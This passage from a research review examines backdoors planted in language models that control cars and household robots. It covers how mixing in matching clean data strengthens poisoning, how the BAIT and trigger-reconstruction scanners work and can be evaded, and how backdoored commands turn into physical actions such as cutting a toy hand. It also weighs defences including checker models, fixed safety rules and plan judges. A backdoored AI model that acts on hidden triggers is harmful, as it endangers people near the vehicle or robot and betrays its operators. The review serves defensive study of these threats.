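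*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to avoid that problem by using a dummy backdoor to remove unknown ones, on the theory that all of them share internal mechanisms. *LLM Forensics* partly supports this theory. It predicts that other backdoors will have similar stages for detecting the trigger, passing the signal on and producing the response, though perhaps in different layers and circuits. A scenario trigger would be a harder test than a fixed string.

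### When clean data helps the attacker

More clean data can make a backdoor stronger if it goes into the same training run as the poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues found this when they mixed number lists from a German-speaking model with ordinary lists, and again in three other settings. The figures below show the percentage of cases in which the unwanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

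| Setting | Poisoned examples only | With similar clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on outdated bird names, judged on whether it writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on answers that game a test, judged on harmful replies to unrelated questions | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Small image classifier trained on digits mislabelled as 7, judged on other digits | 9.8 | 60.5 |

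The behaviour stayed rare without the trigger. The middle row is the weakest result, because the untrained model already gave harmful replies 4.3% of the time and the figures are the highest rate each run reached during training.

The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. In the test-gaming experiment, Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching clean examples with four common training datasets. The rate of harmful replies fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions and to 6.0% with maths problems, no higher than with the poisoned examples alone. In the image test, adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits of the same kinds as the poisoned ones raised the rate to 60.5%, but adding 9,000 other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

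Their regression model gives a formula for the share $L$ of the unwanted behaviour that a model shows when the trigger is present:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $c$ is much larger because a name is a small part of the prompt. With illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L=0.03$ on their own and $L=0.76$ with 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples added. With unrelated clean data, $L$ stays at 0.03. The formula is incomplete because it can't explain why a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

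None of this shows that further fine-tuning on clean data strengthens a backdoor, because by then the poisoned examples are no longer in the training data. The risk is to a developer who buys driving data, trains a trial model on it alone, sees nothing wrong, and then mixes it with their own clean driving data. Clarke and colleagues saw the strongest effect when the clean data closely matched the task, as this developer's would. They tested two small language models and an image classifier, but not driving decisions.

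Clarke and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless data stopped models from misbehaving on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour came back when a prompt contained cues from the original training. This fits the simplified model above, since clean examples can lower $w_{\text{task}}$ but not $w_{\text{trigger}}$. A developer therefore can't use ordinary tests to check whether further fine-tuning removed the backdoor. In BALD, clean accuracy was 100% before and after that training, but the trigger phrase still made the model choose the wrong lane more than half the time.

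### Finding the trigger first

If training on the known trigger works well, a defender might try to recover the trigger from the model and then train against it. One recent scanner reconstructs what the attacker wants the model to write, and another reconstructs the trigger.

The first comes from Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. It relies on the way an LLM learns a fixed malicious answer. Training ties each word of that answer so closely to the next that the first word can bring out the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT takes 20 harmless prompts, appends one candidate first token $a_1$ to each, and checks whether the model continues in the same way every time. At step $t$ it estimates

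$$Q_t=\mathbb{E}_x\big[P(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big],$$

where $x$ ranges over the harmless prompts. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and averages $Q_t$ over each resulting sequence. If the highest average, which Shen and colleagues call the Q-score, is above 0.9, BAIT flags the model.

Shen and colleagues report that BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across their 153 models, where 1 means perfect separation of backdoored from clean models and 0.5 means guessing. Five older methods averaged about 0.61. BAIT gave a *BadAgent* model a Q-score of 0.92 and its clean counterpart 0.48, so a backdoor that survives fine-tuning can still be detected. BAIT also works through an interface that returns word probabilities. On a backdoored GPT-3.5, it recovered the whole planted command, an instruction to delete a database.

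In tests, an attacker could evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the malicious answer through clean training examples, which brought the Q-score just below 0.9. But this required altering 40% of the training data. It also cut ordinary performance to about two thirds of its original level and made the backdoor fire on roughly a tenth of prompts without the trigger.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* looks for the trigger itself. Its first step exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and let it write, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, trigger and all. The scanner collects the strings that recur and tests pieces of them as possible triggers, giving each candidate $x$ the score

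$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}},$$

averaged over several ordinary prompts. The three terms measure how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate, how uncertain the model's output is, and how likely its usual answer remains. The Greek letters are weights. All three terms tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrower set of answers. Finally, the scanner puts the ten best candidates into prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

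Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed hostile message and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 25%. On the harder task of insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six models, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and many carried their backdoor in a LoRA adapter, as a downloaded driving model might. Bullwinkel and colleagues report slightly higher detection rates than BAIT on the same models, but their scanner needs the weights, so it can't examine a model available only through an interface.

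Detecting a backdoor often takes only an approximate match to its trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Removing the backdoor is harder, because the corrective training should cover every phrase that still works. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that their attack on household planners, which can plant 20 triggers in one soft prompt, weakens both the Haystack and BAIT scanners by spreading the signal over many triggers. This is plausible for Haystack, since each trigger appears in fewer poisoned examples. It is less convincing for BAIT, which looks for the malicious answer. In the main version of the attack, all the triggers lead to the same plan with the knife, which should make that answer easier to find. Finding one trigger would be enough to reject the soft prompt, but training against only that trigger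 might leave the others in place.

Al Nahian and colleagues didn't run either scanner on their models. Their appendix lists possible defences as future work. One is to mask input words at random to see which ones change the output. Most of the others check the robot's plan or actions instead of repairing the model.

### Could a scanner find a scene?

BALD's word trigger looks like a good target for both scanners, because the same phrase appears in every poisoned example. BAIT might recover the trigger along with the answer, since the false argument includes the phrase "Arcane parlance rule". But a driving model's ordinary answers follow a fixed template, so even a clean model would continue in nearly the same words from one prompt to the next and could get a high Q-score from BAIT. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settles on harmless strings that score higher than the real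 target, so someone has to judge whether the result is suspicious, and "Accelerate" wouldn't look suspicious on its own.

When the trigger is a scene, there is no single string to reconstruct. *Lethe* (2025) even calls attacks that fire on a meaning or topic "triggerless". *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes trigger reconstruction as fundamentally inapplicable to poisoned models with no explicit trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their method focuses on fixed triggers. Scene triggers also complicate the final check for changed behaviour, because even a clean driving model should change its decision when the text mentions an obstacle.

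Text sampled from a backdoored model may reveal little about the trigger, as one small experiment suggests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book that wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The test was less thorough than the Haystack scanner's first step because it used the same sampling settings throughout and stopped each text after 30 tokens. The paper's scoring method ranked the question second out of 512, between two meaningless snippets of arithmetic and digits, so a patient reader could have noticed the topic.

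BALD's scenario trigger may be easier to find than the Harry Potter trigger, because its training responses contain a fixed string, the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". A model that leaks its poisoned examples would probably leak that string too, and BAIT might complete it from the first few words. Neither scanner would have to reconstruct the scene, since the law describes it. An attacker could leave out the law, but the attack would then succeed much less often. These are predictions based on how the scanners work, and running both on a model fine-tuned with the published BALD recipe would be an easy way to test them.

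After a successful scan, the developer still has to choose between repairing the model and replacing it. Repairing it with clean post-fine-tuning requires trustworthy driving data, which the developer could instead use to train a general model from a trusted source. On HighwayEnv, LLaMA2 with only benign fine-tuning matched the repaired model's perfect accuracy on clean inputs. The choice is even simpler for the household planners that Al Nahian and colleagues attacked, because the backdoor is only in the soft prompt. The owner can delete that prompt and train a new one for the unmodified model on the server.

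## Does a triggered decision reach the vehicle or robot, and can a check stop it?

Most of BALD's success rates count wrong answers, not crashes or injuries. In the nuScenes test, for example, the attack succeeds when the model outputs "Acceleration". The household test goes further because a simulated robot carries out the plan, and later studies have tested backdoors on a small robot car and a real robot arm. Whether a wrong answer becomes a movement depends on the software between the model and the motors, which developers can also use to check the decision.

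### From an answer to a movement

nuScenes consists of recordings, so the model's decision can't change what happens next. HighwayEnv can carry out a lane choice, but Jiao and colleagues report only how often the model chose the wrong lane, not how often the car crashed. In their published example, one wrong choice could well be enough, since it leaves the car 1.2 seconds from a collision.

On a street, the backdoor may have to fire more than once to cause a crash. The car in the grey-bin example is travelling at 6 mph (2.7 metres per second). Suppose the bin is 10 metres ahead, the model makes one decision a second, and "accelerate" means gaining 2 metres per second every second. After one second the car has covered 3.7 metres, and firm braking (5 m/s²) would still stop it within another 2.2 metres. After two seconds it is 0.6 metres from the bin and needs 4.5 metres to stop, so two wrong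 decisions in a row would cause the crash. If the decisions were independent, GPT-3.5's 78% success rate would give a 61% chance of both being wrong. The real figure is probably closer to 78%, because two descriptions of the same bin a second apart will be very similar.

The VirtualHome simulator runs the program the model writes. The program includes checks, such as whether the robot is close enough to a knife to grab it. These checks test only whether a step is possible, so a malicious step passes as easily as a normal one. A real robot would also have to locate the knife and grip it properly, which the simulator's built-in "grab" command largely leaves out.

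Al Nahian and colleagues ran a malicious plan on a real robot, an industrial arm with a gripper on a wheeled base. The table in front of it held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. When someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word, it put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand. The first five of the six steps are the same as for slicing an apple, so a bystander would have had little warning.

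This demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it has no reported success rate. The method's high attack success rates were measured on written plans, and its simulator results cover only requests without a trigger.

### When the command comes in a second step

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, traced a backdoor from a typed instruction to a moving robot. Their system runs on ROS 2, widely used software that passes messages between the parts of a robot. The language model turns the instruction into a JSON command, which is text with named values for the forward speed, turning speed and duration. Another program converts the command into motion.

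They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, based on Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek, and put the backdoor in a LoRA adapter. They tested it in Turtlesim, a simple simulator, and on a small robot car. The trigger was the phrase "robot car", and the attacker's action was a left turn, whatever the user had asked for. A request to move "the car" forward should work normally, but a request to move "the robot car" forward should make it turn left.

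Each training set had about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. In one set, the poisoned examples taught the model to write the wrong instruction in words, such as "Turn left", and it did so. But when the software prompted the model again for the JSON command, the model generally followed the user's request and the robot acted correctly. Xie and Wei-Kocsis say the attack did not reliably carry over to the JSON command, but they give no rate.

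In the other set, the poisoned examples contained the JSON command itself. The robot then turned left in about 83% of triggered tests, averaged over the models, and still handled more than 93% of ordinary requests correctly. Xie and Wei-Kocsis call the attack stealthy, which slightly overstates it. The clean system scored nearly 100% on the same four simple movements, so a developer could notice a drop of several points. An owner is also quite likely to say the trigger phrase, "robot car", by accident.

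The first result matters for any attack that works through false reasoning, because that reasoning helps the attacker only if the command follows from it. With a second prompt, the model can start again from the user's request, and the poisoned data did not train it to write a bad command at that point.

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* reports a similar gap in an attempt to poison only a model's thoughts. In the largest run, with 280 poisoned examples, the planted logic appeared in about 64% of the model's thoughts on test problems but in only 14% of its answers. The model tended to return to its normal logic at the marker that separates the thoughts from the answer.

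BALD avoids this problem because the model outputs its reasoning and decision in a single response, and the poisoned examples change both. On nuScenes, the response is a JSON object with one field for the reasoning and another for the decision. In the household test, it is the program that the robot runs. BALD therefore resembles the version of Xie and Wei-Kocsis' attack that worked, so the failure of the other version is not evidence against BALD.

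A developer might still weaken BALD by asking for the reasoning and the decision in separate prompts, since the attacker trained the model to give them together. I wouldn't rely on this without testing it, because the word trigger would still be in the second prompt and could set off the backdoor again. An attacker who expected two prompts could also train for them.

The second step also has to use the original request, because accurately translating a bad plan into machine instructions gives no protection. The harmful plan in Al Nahian and colleagues' study was also in words, yet it reached the robot arm, presumably because the software that moved the arm worked from the plan alone.

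### Comparing the command with the request

As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis added a second language model, Llama-3-8B, between the first model and the robot's controls. The second model compares the user's instruction with the proposed command and blocks the command if they don't match. It doesn't receive the first model's reasoning, so a false argument there can't affect its decision. The attack success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on ordinary requests.

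The remaining 20% is high for such an easy comparison. Roughly a quarter of the bad commands got through, although every one of them was a left turn that the user hadn't asked for. With only four possible movements, a short program that searched the instruction for words like "forward" might have done better, and a stronger model probably would have. Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried models with about three billion parameters, but their judgements were inconsistent.

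The larger problem is the delay, which rose from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. These times exclude the DeepSeek model, whose speed varied too much after fine-tuning. A car moving at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) would travel 240 to 270 metres in that time. A household robot could wait that long before starting a chore, but not before every step. Some of the delay is probably avoidable, because the first model answers in under a second and another model of similar size that returned only "yes" or "no" should not take 8 seconds.

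This check works when the user's instruction rules out the attacker's action. The robot car's left turn contradicts a request to go forward, whatever the surroundings look like. BALD's highway attack also contradicts the system prompt's instruction to choose the lane with the longer time to collision. A checker that received the system prompt and both times to collision could catch the attack, whether the trigger phrase came from the query or from a stored entry.

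The grey bin case is harder to check. In the published example, the car's instruction is to stay in its lane and go straight on, and accelerating is consistent with that. A checker that compared only the instruction with the command would approve it. To detect the danger, the checker would also need the scene description and enough driving knowledge to determine that the car should slow down. It would then be a second driving model, with errors of its own.

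Some scenes don't cause this difficulty. The kitchen trigger is a place, but a checker should still detect the steps with the knife, and ReAgent probably would.

### Fixed rules for a car

A rule can be much faster than a second model. On HighwayEnv, the correct decision depends on two numbers, the times to collision $T_{\text{left}}$ and $T_{\text{right}}$. A program could reject the chosen lane $c$ unless

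$$T_c=\max(T_{\text{left}},\,T_{\text{right}}).$$

This rule would stop every wrong lane choice, whichever trigger caused it. But it would make the language model unnecessary, since the rule already picks the lane. A more realistic rule would reject only lanes with a time to collision under, say, three seconds, and leave other choices to the model. It would still block the lane with 1.2 seconds, but it would allow a lane with 4.8 seconds when the other has 7.7. BALD counts that choice as wrong, though it isn't an immediate danger.

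The rule should take its numbers from the sensors or the simulator, not from the prompt, because an attacker who can insert "in Arcane parlance" into the prompt can probably change a number there too.

A rule for the grey bin could allow acceleration only if the car would still be able to stop in time afterwards. Let $v$ be the current speed, $a$ the acceleration, $b$ the braking rate, $\Delta$ the time between decisions and $d$ the distance to the nearest object in the car's path. The condition is

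$$v\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2+\frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}<d.$$

In the example with the bin 10 metres away, the left side is 5.9 metres at the first decision, so the rule allows the car to accelerate. A second later, the left side is 10.1 metres and only 6.3 metres remain, so the rule forces the car to brake. The car stops about four metres short of the bin.

The rule can be applied without knowing the trigger, so it works the same whether the bin is grey or blue. This is an advantage over ONION and the scanners, which had trouble with scenes. The sensors must detect an object and measure its distance, but they don't have to identify it.

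A single inequality is not enough in real traffic because other road users move. Reachability analysis calculates everywhere a vehicle could get to within a given time. Huang and colleagues describe filters that use this analysis to reject a language model's plan if carrying out the plan would lead outside a set of safe states calculated in advance. *SanDRA* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to driving decisions made by language models.

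Traffic law can supply further rules. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, covers work that translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, a formal language that can express time limits. Software can use the translated rules to restrict a vehicle's planner or to monitor the vehicle as it drives. *AgentSpec* (2025) takes rules from an earlier driving project and enforces them while the vehicle is running. One violation it handles is entering a junction on a green light without giving way.

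A rejected decision also needs a safe replacement. Braking is reasonable in front of a bin but can be dangerous in a fast lane, and an attacker might be satisfied with a car that stops whenever the trigger appears. With Obidov and colleagues' walking robot, the attacker's aim was to make the robot stop, so a safety rule that responds to danger by stopping it would do nothing against that attack.

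### Why a household plan needs more than one rule

The rule "never cut a hand" would work against Al Nahian and colleagues' plan, and "never put a knife on a bed" would stop BALD's, but a developer has to think of each rule before an attacker thinks of the harm. The BALD household prompt lists about 115 objects and rooms, which gives roughly 13,000 ordered pairs for the command to put one thing in another. Most of these pairs are harmless or make no sense, but developers have to find the harmful ones to write rules against them.

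Some harms also come from several steps that each look harmless. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Temporal logic can express a rule about such a sequence, but *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) argues that methods based on it require someone to list every possible safety condition in advance. Huang and colleagues also describe simpler filters that check whether a robot has room to move, but these would miss the contaminated cup.

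*AgentSpec* reports that its rules stopped a household agent from carrying out any of the risky tasks in its test, while the agent kept most of its ability to do safe ones. The test sorted the risky tasks into ten known categories. The result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the rules would stop a backdoored agent, because an attacker can look for a harm that the rules don't cover.

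Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tried to avoid listing every danger by hand. The designer writes a few general rules, such as not harming anyone. A separate, trusted language model then reads a map of the robot's surroundings and turns the general rules into specific ones, which the system joins together:

$$\varphi_{\text{safe}}=\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n.$$

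A rule might forbid the robot from ever entering a certain region. An ordinary program checks the plan against the rules step by step and replaces a plan that fails. In one test on a real robot, the map was empty at first, so the system let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, the system added a rule that stopped the robot from driving into them.

The main tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The most effective ones produced unsafe behaviour 92.3% of the time without the guardrail and 2.3% with it, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. When the attacker could see the guardrail's internal state and adapt to it, the rate was 5.2%. On the real robot, the guardrail blocked all 35 harmful requests, though with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

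Ravichandran and colleagues didn't test backdoors, but their method should work fairly well against them because it checks the plan regardless of the reason for it. The trusted model never receives the user's request, so a trigger word there can't affect it. A trigger scene would reach the trusted model through the map, but it would be harmless as long as that model has no backdoor of its own.

The guarantee covers only the rules the trusted model generates. Most of the failures came from missing rules, for instance where the model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. A knife on a bed requires the same kind of inference. The method also needs an accurate map, so it can't protect anyone from an object the robot's sensors don't detect.

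### Asking a model to judge the plan

Altaweel and colleagues used a language model instead of fixed rules to judge whether a plan is malicious. They started with 750 normal VirtualHome plans and inserted harmful behaviour from a list of 91 examples, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

They compared judging the whole plan at once with judging it step by step, while a second model call tracked how each step changed the room. "Caught" is the percentage of malicious plans that the judge flagged, and "correct" is the percentage of flagged plans that were malicious.

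| Judge | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct | Step by step: caught | Step by step: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5 | 96.3 | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.7 | 92.4 | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 53.2 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 50.7 | 90.3 | – | – |

Checking plans step by step made the three best judges worse. They caught about as many malicious plans as before but raised many more false alarms, for example when a robot threw away clean towels or turned on a light after a different one had gone off. A single step can look suspicious without the steps that follow it. For the three weaker judges, Altaweel and colleagues report that the step-by-step method helped, especially when the harmful steps were far apart.

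False alarms would matter more in a home than these figures suggest, because nearly every real plan is harmless. If the test had equal numbers of malicious and normal plans, Grok-3-mini flagged about 7% of the normal ones when it checked whole plans. At that rate, a robot with 20 chores a day would stop needlessly about three times every two days. With the step-by-step method, it would stop needlessly more than eight times a day.

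The steps with the knife in BALD's household plan come one after another at the end, which should make the plan fairly easy to judge in one respect. But the test covers six kinds of harm: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning and the loss of important items. None of them clearly includes a knife left where somebody might lie down on it, so the test doesn't show how often these judges would catch that danger.
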